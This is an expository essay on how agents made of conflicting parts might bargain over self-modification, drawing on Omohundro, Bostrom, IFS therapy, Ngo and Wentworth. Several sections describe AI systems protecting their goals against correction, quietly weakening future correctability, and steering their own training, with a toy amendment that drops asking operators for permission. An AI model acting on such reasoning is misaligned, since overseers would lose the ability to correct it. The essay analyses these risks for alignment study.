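# Internal bargaining over self-modification: how an agent made of conflicting parts decides what to become

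## What it means for a divided agent to change itself

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its preferences about what happens. Self-modification is an action that changes the agent itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that people can do this only crudely, because nobody can yet edit a brain with any precision. A program with access to its own code has much better means of changing itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's capability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making, including the layer that determines which further self-edits the agent accepts.

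A divided agent has conflicting preferences. A change to itself may serve some of them and harm others, so what the agent becomes depends on how it settles the conflict. It might use a vote, a veto, a bargain or a fixed set of weights. The standard theory of self-modification starts from a simpler case, an agent with one consistent set of goals.

### Why a unified agent would protect its goals

The argument uses two terms from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how good it is for an agent. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

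In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, whatever those functions contain. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. He reasoned that a system chooses actions by how much they further its goals, and that rewriting its own software is one of the actions available to it. A rewrite that makes the system faster and leaves its goals alone improves everything it does afterwards. A rewrite that changes the goals directs all its later activity toward something else, which is a loss by the goals it has when it makes the choice. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation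 or an arsonist's suggestion, and would then work against everything it had wanted.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the same tendency goal-content integrity. He limited it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake, since any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. He also considered this tendency in a sense more basic than self-preservation. A software agent can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of one particular body may matter little to it, but the survival of its goals matters a good deal.

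This matters for AI safety because the people responsible for an AI system may be the ones who want to change it. Correction here means a change that those people make to the system's goals or behaviour, and a corrigible system accepts and supports such changes. If the argument holds, AI systems are not corrigible by default.

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into mathematics. In their model the agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. Choosing the present function again counts as no modification. Write u₁ for the function the agent has now and u₂ for a candidate replacement. A careful agent works out what it would do once it had u₂, and then scores that whole course of events with u₁:

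value = u₁(step 1) + γ·u₁(step 2) + γ²·u₁(step 3) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes near events count more than distant ones. A later self that pursues u₂ will choose whatever is best by u₂. Judged by u₁, that choice is at most as good as what a later self with u₁ would have chosen, so the agent gains nothing by switching. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for such an agent is essentially non-modifying. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that one such policy exists.

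The proof assumes that the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges the future by its present utility function. Without foresight, the agent has no reason to avoid a harmful edit, and if it scores each future step with whatever function it will have by then, it has a reason to seek one out. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with the constant 1. Every outcome is then perfect by its new standard, so the program only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

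Both Omohundro and Bostrom listed exceptions. An agent might adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and let others see this to deter attacks. It might make keeping promises a final goal so that partners will trust it. It might discard part of a utility function that takes up more storage than it is worth, or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Most of these cases fall outside the formal result, which assumes that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about its environment depend on the modifications. That assumption fails once other people can see an agent's goals and react to them. In every exception, though, the agent still has a single set of present goals, and those goals recommend the change.

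Philosophers have also disputed the argument for the unified case. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has at the time. It does nothing to frustrate the goal until after the change, when it no longer has that goal. In a forum debate on the paper, one critic replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish to do so unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational at the moment she chooses not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

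The reply seems right for any agent that judges the future by its present goals, which is the kind Everitt and colleagues describe. But the objection shows that judging this way is an assumption about the agent beyond bare means-end rationality. Southan, in the same debate, accepted that an AI system might keep its goals for other reasons.

### The assumption of a single set of goals

The argument assumes that the agent has a single present utility function. The model in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same assumption, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". The usual defence is that any other kind of agent wastes resources. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It can drive round the three cities for ever, spending time and fuel,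 without ending up better off by its own standards. He argues that a system able to inspect itself would notice such flaws and remove them until it behaved like an expected-utility maximiser.

Tarsney is sceptical that optimisation must produce this result. Bostrom makes the related point that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never meets anyone in a position to exploit them. Even if the pressure towards consistency is strong, it does not determine which consistent agent will result. The traveller can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal puts a different city at the top of the list.

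Omohundro recognized that realistic systems would have conflicting goals. His chess player, for example, might also be meant to play checkers, and would need some way to weigh one game against the other. He also noted that when an agent has many components, conflict between them often makes the whole agent irrational, even if each component is rational. He expected a self-improving system to clarify its goals and write them into one function. It may well do so, but the components disagree about how that function should weight those goals.

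This difficulty arises even in everyday purchases. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) asks whether a buyer should treat sustainability as equal to safety, or as three times or one and a half times as important. The example shows that a list of values comes without weights, and that something has to supply them. Heylighen also concludes that nobody could compute a realistic utility function, and that the usual predictions about the goals of AI systems therefore fail. That goes further than the example supports, because an agent could fiercely guard a rough and incomplete set of goals.

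*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in the related argument for self-preservation, which is that staying in existence can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. The argument for goal preservation has the same gap. Keeping the wish to play chess serves that wish, but whether it serves an agent that also wants to play checkers depends on how much time the two games take from each other and how much each matters to the agent.

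### Parts, amendments and a worked example

A part is a component with its own preferences inside an agent; many authors call it a "subagent". *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that higher-level agents consist of interacting subagents, each with its own preferences, behaviour and way of learning. Whether minds or machines are built this way is a separate question. For now, any consistent set of preferences that conflicts with another set in the same agent counts as a part.

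An amendment is a change that an agent makes or accepts to its own goals, the weights among them, or its decision rules. In a divided agent, Omohundro's argument applies to each part separately. Each part has a reason to resist amendments that would weaken its own goal, and often a reason to welcome those that would weaken a rival's. The argument therefore doesn't lead to a single conclusion for the agent as a whole.

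From here on, the example is a made-up AI assistant with three parts. Task wants the assistant to get its assigned work done, Deference wants it to follow its operators' wishes, and Curiosity wants it to explore. Each part has a bargaining weight, which is its share of influence over the joint decision. Task has 45%, Deference 30% and Curiosity 25%. The assistant can stay as it is or adopt one of three amendments, and each part scores every option from 0 to 10.

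| Option | What changes | Task (45%) | Deference (30%) | Curiosity (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Nothing | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| No exploring | The assistant gives up exploration | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| No asking permission | The assistant stops checking with its operators before it acts | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Compromise | The assistant explores within limits that its operators approve | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The numbers are made up for illustration and don't describe a real system. A weight could be, for example, a share of votes, a multiplier on scores or a chance of getting to decide, and a decision rule has to specify which. A point on Task's scale may not mean as much as a point on Curiosity's. Only some decision rules require the scales to be comparable.

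Comparing the compromise with the status quo requires neither weights nor a common scale, because all three parts score the compromise higher. This makes it a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one part better off and none worse off. The other two amendments each give Task more than the compromise does, but each leaves one part with nothing.

The scores count everything that follows from an option, including any later amendments it makes more likely. Curiosity's zero for "no exploring" therefore reflects long-term consequences as well as the loss of exploring this week. It also rests on the assumption that Southan and colleagues dispute, because Curiosity is scoring a future in which it may no longer exist. If parts did not care what happens after their removal, they would have much less to bargain over.

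### How an amendment differs from an ordinary choice

Suppose the assistant spends a day on assigned work and does no exploring. Curiosity loses that day, but it enters the next decision with the same preferences and the same 25%, and it can bargain for time to explore. Losses of this kind can even out over time. But an amendment that removes exploration from the assistant's goals also changes which parts take part in later decisions, and it may leave no part that would want exploration restored.

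Each part therefore has to consider how a proposal would affect its later influence, as well as the proposal's immediate content. Deference might do well to refuse an amendment that improved its position this year but halved its weight from then on. Task might support an amendment that was of little use in itself because it removed a rival. Since the scores are in effect forecasts, a part that forecasts badly may agree to an amendment that leads to its own removal.

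An amendment also differs from an ordinary choice in the standards by which the agent judges the outcome. After an ordinary choice, the agent can regret it by the standards it had at the time. An amendment changes those standards, so an assistant that no longer values exploration may review the change and find it excellent. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem for a unified agent by having it judge every future with its present utility function. The divided agent has three present functions, and each assigns a different value to the same future.

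An amendment can also change the rules for making later amendments. The assistant could give Deference a veto over later changes, or require that all parts consent to them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* warns that an agent able to modify which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while making future correction less effective. Operators who watched only the assistant's daily work might see nothing wrong until they tried to change the assistant.

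Three results are possible once such an agent begins to amend itself. The parts may reach a compromise that stays fixed, which is called lock-in if the agent's own rules no longer allow it to leave that state. A part may also be suppressed, meaning that it permanently loses what it cares about or its say in later decisions. It can lose one without the other. Under "no asking permission", for example, Deference might still hold 30% of the votes but have lost what it cares about. Finally, the values may be unstable, with each amendment open to being displaced by another. The assistant might give up exploring in the spring, take it up again in the summer and stop asking permission by autumn.

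Lock-in implies nothing about fairness, since an agent can lock in either terms that all its parts accepted or the removal of one of those parts.

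## Models of a mind as several competing parts

The assistant with three parts is invented, and each of its parts can score an amendment by its long-term effects. People who claim that real minds have parts mostly describe simpler parts. They disagree about how much a part knows, how it influences action and how it can change, and these properties affect whether the parts of a mind can bargain at all.

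The best-known version of this idea is in *The Society of Mind* (1986) by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which describes the mind as a large collection of small processes, each too simple to count as a mind. In one of his examples, a child playing with blocks has one process that builds towers and another that knocks them down. Both belong to a broader process for play, which competes with processes for eating and sleeping. Minsky proposed that the longer the lower processes stay in conflict, the weaker the process above them becomes against its rivals. If the building and wrecking processes stay in conflict, hunger takes over and the child stops playing, so neither process gets to continue.

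### Parts that vote for attention

Kaj Sotala's series *Multiagent Models of Mind* gives a more detailed account of how parts might control action. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), he designs an imaginary robot using ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. One of these is global workspace theory, which describes consciousness as a space of very limited capacity that many brain systems can read from and write to.

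The robot's workspace holds one item at a time, such as a fear, an image or an intention to make breakfast. The robot's parts submit items, and each submission is in effect a vote for that item. At each step the robot picks one item at random, with chances proportional to the votes. It acts on an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps.

This rule gives a good deal of power to parts that want to prevent something. Suppose an intention must win three draws in a row and has 60% of the votes. On average the robot needs about 9 draws before it acts. A part that dislikes the action can add votes to any distraction, and if that cuts the intention's share to 40%, the average wait rises to about 24 draws. By then the chance to act may have passed. (The numbers are illustrative; Sotala's design doesn't specify any.)

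Sotala's robot acquires most of its parts through bad experiences. When it burns its finger on a stove, it stores the memory and trains a fear model, which raises an alarm in similar situations. A "manager" learns which actions tend to set off the alarm and votes against them in advance. A "firefighter" acts once the alarm has gone off and tries to end it quickly. A general planner looks for the most rewarding action but has few votes. Another part has no access to the votes, so it explains the robot's behaviour afterwards as if one agent had chosen it.

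The parts see only what reaches the workspace, not each other, but they still influence one another. Suppose curiosity proposes touching the stove again while the planner proposes cooking dinner. A manager that wants to avoid burns will learn that voting for dinner keeps curiosity's proposal out. The manager and the planner look like allies to an observer, although neither has made the other an offer.

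### Internal Family Systems and the evidence for it

Sotala designed the robot to make sense of Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. IFS calls the parts that hold painful memories exiles. Managers try to keep those memories from surfacing, so a manager might lead someone who fears rejection to avoid asking people out. Firefighters numb or distract the person when the memories surface anyway, so a firefighter might lead the same person to drink after being turned down. IFS also holds that everyone has a Self, a calm and curious state from which they can deal with their parts.

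In a session, the client talks to the protective parts and gradually persuades them to allow access to an exile. The client then shows the exile that the old danger is over, which lets the protectors take on other roles. The therapy treats this as real negotiation. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Is Going On In IFS?*, clients are supposed to find out whether a part accepts a bargain, rather than decide the answer themselves.

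This is an amendment by persuasion. The manager gives up its old role because its forecast of danger has changed, so the other parts don't have to outvote it. Sotala thinks this happens when a stored memory enters the workspace, where other systems can compare it with what they know. If the brain concludes that it could now handle the situation, it no longer needs to avoid it. He interprets the Self as the state in which no part has a disproportionate share of the votes.

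Even people who find the method useful disagree about what a part is. In Kseib's (2021) interview *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, Schwartz said that people are born with parts, which are helpful until trauma forces them into harmful roles. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”*, more modestly describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, according to partly innate and partly learned rules. One of his examples is a "confuser" part that muddles a person whenever they think about something unpleasant. On his reading, the person once happened to become confused, the discomfort went away, and the brain learned to repeat the confusion. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, calls parts "stuck modes", bundles of emotional reactions that feel like separate entities. His ideal, unlike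 Schwartz's, is to have no parts, though he doubts that anyone can fully achieve this.

There is little evidence for internal family systems (IFS) therapy, and even less for its claims about parts. Sotala wrote in 2019 that he had found little peer-reviewed support beyond a few pilot and proof-of-concept studies, and he relied mainly on his own experience and that of people he knew. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a book on IFS treats it as the latest in a line of fashionable therapies that do well in their first few small studies. *Internal family systems therapy* (2022), an article in the Australian psychology magazine InPsych, is more positive and presents the method as evidence-based, with a growing body of research.

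Even a large, successful trial could show only that patients improve, not that they improve because they have exiles and managers. Sotala himself suggests that treating a lonely memory as if it were a child brings the experience of being cared for into that memory and changes what the brain had learned from it. That could work whether or not the child is a separate part. Some people report meeting named characters with faces, while Sotala's own parts feel to him more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire", so the characters may be one way of picturing a conflict.

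### Agents inside agents

The same pattern appears in companies, which have departments, and states, which have citizens. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wants a single theory for all these cases. He explains the idea in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with the language model Claude, where he calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents.

Kulveit decides what counts as an agent using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He is interested in systems where this is useful on at least two levels, the whole and its parts. The whole can be the weaker agent, as in his example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency of its own but much less than its members.

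Kulveit argues that no good mathematics exists for agents made of conflicting parts. He wants the whole and its parts to be the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory applies at every level. A model in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.

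He sees that last case in people who try to suppress or delete parts of themselves, and in people who live under what he calls an "internal dictatorship". He aims for an arrangement in which his own desires can trust the whole, and he would like a theory explaining what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. He expects similar questions to arise in AI. A system might learn one tendency to be helpful and another to avoid harm, and these could interact while the system prepares data for its own further training. That training would be an amendment, and the balance between the two tendencies could affect what it changes.

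### Ngo's coalitional frame

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes more specific claims about how such parts would shape an agent's goals over time. *Coalitional agency* (2024) starts from the tension between an agent's tendency to preserve its existing goals, which Omohundro and Bostrom described, and the pressure to change them as it learns. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who then discovers that souls and heaven don't exist. Keeping the goal unchanged would mean acting on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which heaven did exist. It would make more sense to drop the goal or adapt it, for instance to avoiding torture in this life.

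Ngo calls the second pressure systematisation, and he has argued that it could eventually turn an AI system's many goals into one simple goal that humans would find worthless. His coalitional frame describes how existing goals might resist this. The frame has three premises, and he raises an objection to each.

One premise is that goals behave like parts that pursue their own interests, understand their situation, and even have a sense of self-preservation. Ngo notes that people still dispute whether whole AI systems have this awareness, so attributing it to their components is more speculative. He answers that conflict within humans is hard to describe without such awareness, and that patterns in one kind of agent often recur in others. He finds the premise plausible for large parts, such as a broad worldview, and less so for smaller ones. His appeal to humans is weaker than it looks, because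 critics of IFS claim they can describe the same conflicts without such parts.

Ngo also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of systematising its other goals, and that bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop. One objection is that an AI system may have no say in how its goals develop, because it is trained by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to improve its results. Ngo expects this to change as systems become more capable. They could select or write their own training data, choose what to explore or how to think so as to influence the updates, or persuade people to change the training. If so, much would depend on which part directs the system's behaviour during training, since a brief advantage then could become permanent.

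Ngo's remaining premise is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but do affect the parts' bargaining positions and how easily the parts can make binding agreements. For instance, a part that shares human goals might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never does. He objects that nothing outside the agent enforces the agreements. Earlier versions of the agent will have made promises based on mistaken beliefs, and later versions may find those promises very burdensome to keep. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, but he presents this as an open research question.

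Ngo concludes from these premises that an agent's goals depend heavily on where it started. Even "dumb" parts might keep significant influence they secured earlier, while other parts become highly intelligent. He compares this to the way his childhood goals still affect what he does.

Suppose Curiosity was the first part of the assistant to form, and it secured a rule reserving a tenth of the assistant's time for exploration. Task later becomes a far better planner. Curiosity still keeps its tenth if the rule is binding, but otherwise Task will probably find a way around it. So the conclusion depends mostly on whether early agreements hold, which is the point Ngo is least sure about.

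Ngo gives a reason why a cleverer part might keep an old bargain: now that he has more resources, satisfying his past selves' wishes usually takes only a small part of them. This reasoning works well for a fixed request, such as an hour of exploration a week, but less well for a fixed share. As Task gets better at its work, it loses more output with each hour it gives up, so giving up a tenth of its time never becomes a minor sacrifice.

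### What a part needs in order to bargain

Conflicting parts can bargain only if each meets four conditions. A part needs preferences, because otherwise no deal is better or worse for it. It needs enough foresight to compare a deal with its disagreement point, which is what would happen if the parts agreed on nothing. It needs some power over the outcome, such as votes or a veto like the one John Wentworth gives each member of a committee in his model of agents, because otherwise the other parts have no reason to offer it anything. Finally, it needs some means of commitment, since a concession today in return for one tomorrow is worth little if the other part can back out.

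Human drives have preferences, at least in a minimal sense, and they have power. Hunger favours eating, and most people find it hard to ignore. In Sotala's model, a fear gets more votes the more strongly it is activated.

These parts have much narrower foresight. The fear of stoves predicts burns, and the manager predicts the fear. Sotala points out that a manager may therefore guard against the fear instead of the danger, even by stopping the robot from thinking about a risky place at all. The manager that voted for dinner had learned from experience what kept the robot's finger off the stove, without comparing the terms of a deal. It could not have weighed an amendment that helped it this year and removed it the next.

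Firefighters, the parts of a mind that act to quiet a fear, cannot promise each other lasting support, because each is active only while its own fear is. In one of Sotala's examples, a robot's fear of the stove stops it from making breakfast, and a firefighter distracts it with pictures of beautiful robots. This sets off a fear of wasting the day, whose own firefighter finds that more pictures help. Both firefighters support looking at pictures until the pictures calm the fear of the stove, and the first firefighter switches off and stops voting for them. The fear of wasting the day then wins, and the robot rushes to make breakfast, which brings back the fear of the stove.

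Larger and longer-lasting parts come closer to meeting the requirements. A career ambition or a religious outlook includes beliefs about the future and can stay active for decades. People can also supply abilities that their drives lack. When clients in IFS negotiate with a part, they may be imagining what it would accept, in which case they are bargaining with their own model of a drive. But a drive on its own can't foresee that an amendment will reduce its influence, so it can't object on those grounds. This makes it easier to suppress than Curiosity, which can foresee the loss.

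### Whether "parts" name a mechanism

All of these models face the objection that dividing a mind into parts may describe behaviour without explaining what produces it. One critic of Sotala's robot argued in an online discussion that dividing a person into smaller people explains nothing. The critic restated the IFS roles without parts, saying that people have experiences they can't bear to repeat, and that any behaviour that keeps those experiences out of mind, such as denial, distraction or perfectionism, gets reinforced.

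The two accounts can make different predictions. The critic thinks that the brain has a few general abilities, such as signalling distress or punishing others, and that experience teaches it when to use them. On this view, a person can learn to stop criticising themselves but cannot turn the ability to criticise into something else, as a therapist might hope to do with a part. The critic also pointed out that therapy can sometimes remove a pattern like self-criticism quickly, which doesn't happen with physical skills. That would be surprising if each pattern had its own machinery.

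Defenders of the model replied that a learned pattern still exists in some collection of neurons, so a part is no less physical than a habit. They also argued that the model predicts a specific conflict, because managers dread losing control while firefighters will sacrifice almost anything to stop pain. A person can therefore care deeply about their reputation and repeatedly ruin it by drinking. The critic replied that ordinary reinforcement predicts this too, because the relief is immediate and the harm comes later. The defenders compared the mind to a parliament. One can treat a parliament as a single agent, but predicting its votes may require knowing what deals its members make.

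Sotala did not think of parts as small people. He introduced his series by denying that people literally have multiple personalities, and in 2022 he again held that the brain contains processes people have to manage, but that these are not full minds and the confuser is not a sentient agent trying to confuse anyone. Kulveit's test was always about prediction. One reader of his conversation answered that people can model a mind as several agents, but that this achieves little and is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists.

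The dispute affects what it means to suppress a part. If parts are only a way of describing behaviour, two descriptions may fit the same agent equally well, and a part that loses everything under one may not exist under the other. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which Ngo wrote with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor, represents an agent as a probability distribution that makes the outcomes it favours more likely. The paper proves that any such agent that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different parts that combine to reproduce it exactly. The parts don't have to match any identifiable circuit, so being able to divide an agent into parts is no evidence that it works that way.

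### The demand for mathematics

Critics have also complained that coalitional agency is too vague to test. One reader of Ngo's post objected that it offers no model of what a goal is. Another critic argued that if every agent consists of cooperating agents, those agents must consist of further agents, without end. This critic also argued that a simple chess program with a fixed way of scoring positions is a useful agent with no parts, and expected strong optimisation to turn any parts into components of one machine.

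Ngo replied that the division stops at parts with very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup, where planning and habit are hard to tell apart. He thought coalitions help agents that can't calculate everything, because a part that finds no flaw in a clever plan can still warn that such plans usually fail. He agreed that an agent with near-perfect foresight would behave much like an ordinary utility maximiser. In *Coalitional agency* he had already called the idea "speculative and vague" and asked for help making it rigorous.

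The paper with Lee and Kondor supplies some of the missing mathematics. It combines two parts, P₁ and P₂, by multiplying their probabilities for each outcome o, after raising each to the power of that part's weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ ÷ Z

The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. A part's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the part assigns to that outcome. The part benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

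Here is a made-up case with equal weights:

| Outcome | Part A | Part B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts' favourite | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| A's second choice | 8% | 2% | 4.1% |
| B's second choice | 2% | 8% | 4.1% |

Part A's average utility rises from about −0.375 alone to about −0.360 in combination, and part B also gains. Multiplying the parts' probabilities lowers the probability of the outcomes they disagree about and raises the probability of the one they both favour. Averaging the two distributions would instead lower each part's utility to about −0.417. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that averaging can never make one part better off without making another worse off.

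They also prove that with only two possible outcomes, two different parts can't both gain. If one part gives an outcome 60% and the other gives it 90%, any combination falls in between, so the first part gets more of what it favours and the second gets less. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but some sets of parts are incompatible whatever their weights. A part can also gain from joining while one of its own smaller parts loses, so a settlement that looks fair at one level may still involve a loss at the level below.

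These results only partly answer the complaint. The test compares joining with a part having the agent to itself. Most bargains face an easier standard, because the usual alternative to a deal is continued conflict. The parts in this model also never negotiate, and their weights are fixed in advance. The mathematics can therefore show which settlements would benefit every part, but not whether the parts would agree to them or keep to them.

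## Vetoes, incomplete preferences and the incentive to complete them

If every part has a veto, an agent changes course only when no part objects. When two parts disagree about which of two options is better, each blocks the move the other wants, so the agent neither prefers one option nor treats the two as equally good. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) opens with the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that this is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. When a divided agent fills a gap in its preferences, it modifies itself, because some part gives up its power to block a change.

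### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent choosing pizza toppings. It prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and likes both together best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, even if paid a penny. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap either way for free, and would gladly do so for a penny.

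Omohundro's traveller wasted fuel because of circular preferences among three cities. The pizza agent's preferences are not circular. Every swap it accepts is an improvement, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it began with less money. It avoids exploitation even though no utility function over toppings describes its preferences.

The agent's preferences match those of a committee in which one member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushroom, the other wants the reverse, and either can veto a swap. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they don't run in a circle. Each member scores every option, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when switching to it lowers no member's score and raises at least one. The pizza example needs two members, and more tangled preferences need more.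 Like the proof by Lee, Kondor and Ngo that any agent can be split into parts, this result is about how an agent can be described, and doesn't show that the members exist.

The committee model also explains why an agent's history can affect its preferences. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. Similarly, a financial market's behavior depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, who never agree to redistribute it. In a divided agent, the bargaining weights could play the role of wealth, so two agents with the same parts could end up with different values because of their histories.

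One reader asked whether unanimity suits real minds, since a plurality of votes can settle a decision in a model like Sotala's workspace. Another answered that the committee consists only of the parts strong enough to block that decision. This makes the model more realistic, but it leaves weak parts without a veto or protection.

### The contract between John and David

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. The AI researcher Nate Soares had argued to him that the members of such a committee would make deals until the committee acted like a single utility maximiser. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) develop that argument with a new example about the two of them having to share a pizza.

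| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and get three offers, each to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

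John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would promise not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David would promise not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they would then rank every topping, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The deal does not always benefit both. If chances to leave anchovy come up much more often than chances to reach it, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery that decides, when the two sign, whether each promise takes effect. Making John's promise more likely to take effect raises the expected amount of anchovy, and making David's more likely lowers it, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged. The only remaining effect is to shift some probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

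The example doesn't include the odds of each offer, but suppose that all five toppings are equally likely every time. With both vetoes in place, the final pizza is anchovy 16.8% of the time. If only John waives his veto, this rises to 22.4%, and if both do, it falls to 15.2%. So John should always waive his veto, and David should waive his with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | Both vetoes in place | Randomised contract |
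|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain from the change, however much David loves anchovy. Showing this doesn't require comparing a point on John's scale with a point on David's.

The gain is an average calculated before the draw. In two draws out of nine, John gives up his veto while David keeps his. John's average utility is then 2.96, compared with 3.02 without a contract, and he would be glad to back out. The need for enforcement goes deeper than that, as the averages for each combination of vetoes show (with the same odds and no lottery):

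| Who waives a veto | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Only John | 3.13 | 2.96 |
| Only David | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Both | 3.06 | 3.10 |

David does better by keeping his veto whatever John does, and the same is true for John. Yet both would rather that both waived their vetoes than that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they can't rely on goodwill and need a commitment that neither can undo.

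### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example with a condition they call strong incompleteness. An agent has strongly incomplete preferences if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. In the example, the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but does not rank anchovy against either.

No utility function can represent such preferences. If unranked options had the same utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal, although the agent prefers pepperoni.

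This trick works when preferences are incomplete but not strongly incomplete. Suppose an agent has no preference between tea and coffee, and prefers juice to tea. It must then rank juice against coffee, or its preferences over the three drinks would be strongly incomplete. It must prefer juice, because if it preferred coffee to juice, it would also prefer coffee to tea. Unranked options therefore compare in the same way with everything else, and they can safely share a number.

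So an agent either already has a utility function, or has strongly incomplete preferences and can gain from a contract like John and David's. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only the first kind is stable, and that the second has an incentive to modify itself until it becomes a utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down and its parts fail to agree on which contract to sign.

The construction shows less than the phrase "utility maximiser" suggests. It sorts the options into groups, puts the groups in order and numbers them. This determines which option the agent picks from a menu, but not how it weighs a small chance of a very good outcome against the certainty of a decent one, which an expected-utility maximiser must also do.

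### Where the pizza model fits badly

One of the problems Wentworth and Lorell raise themselves is that their John and David are short-sighted when they trade, judging each offer only by the next pizza, but far-sighted when they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. They think this mixture makes sense if something else, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network, sets the agent's preferences in advance. But then the parts don't negotiate. An outside process closes the gaps in the preferences by selecting for better results, and a part that loses out never had a chance to refuse.

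The alternative is to make the parts far-sighted throughout. They may then accept a pizza that neither of them wants, such as a mushroom pizza that they expect to trade to a vegetarian for a sausage pizza. The value of a mushroom pizza depends on how many offers are left and how many vegetarians they expect to meet, so a fixed ranking of toppings would soon be out of date. The paper suggests that the parts commit to a policy that adjusts as they learn.

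The parts may also disagree about the odds. David's 7/9 was correct only because both expected every topping to come up equally often. If John expected very few pepperoni offers, he would demand a higher probability from David, and there might be no probability that both found attractive. But disagreement also lets them bet with or insure each other, which might make a deal possible.

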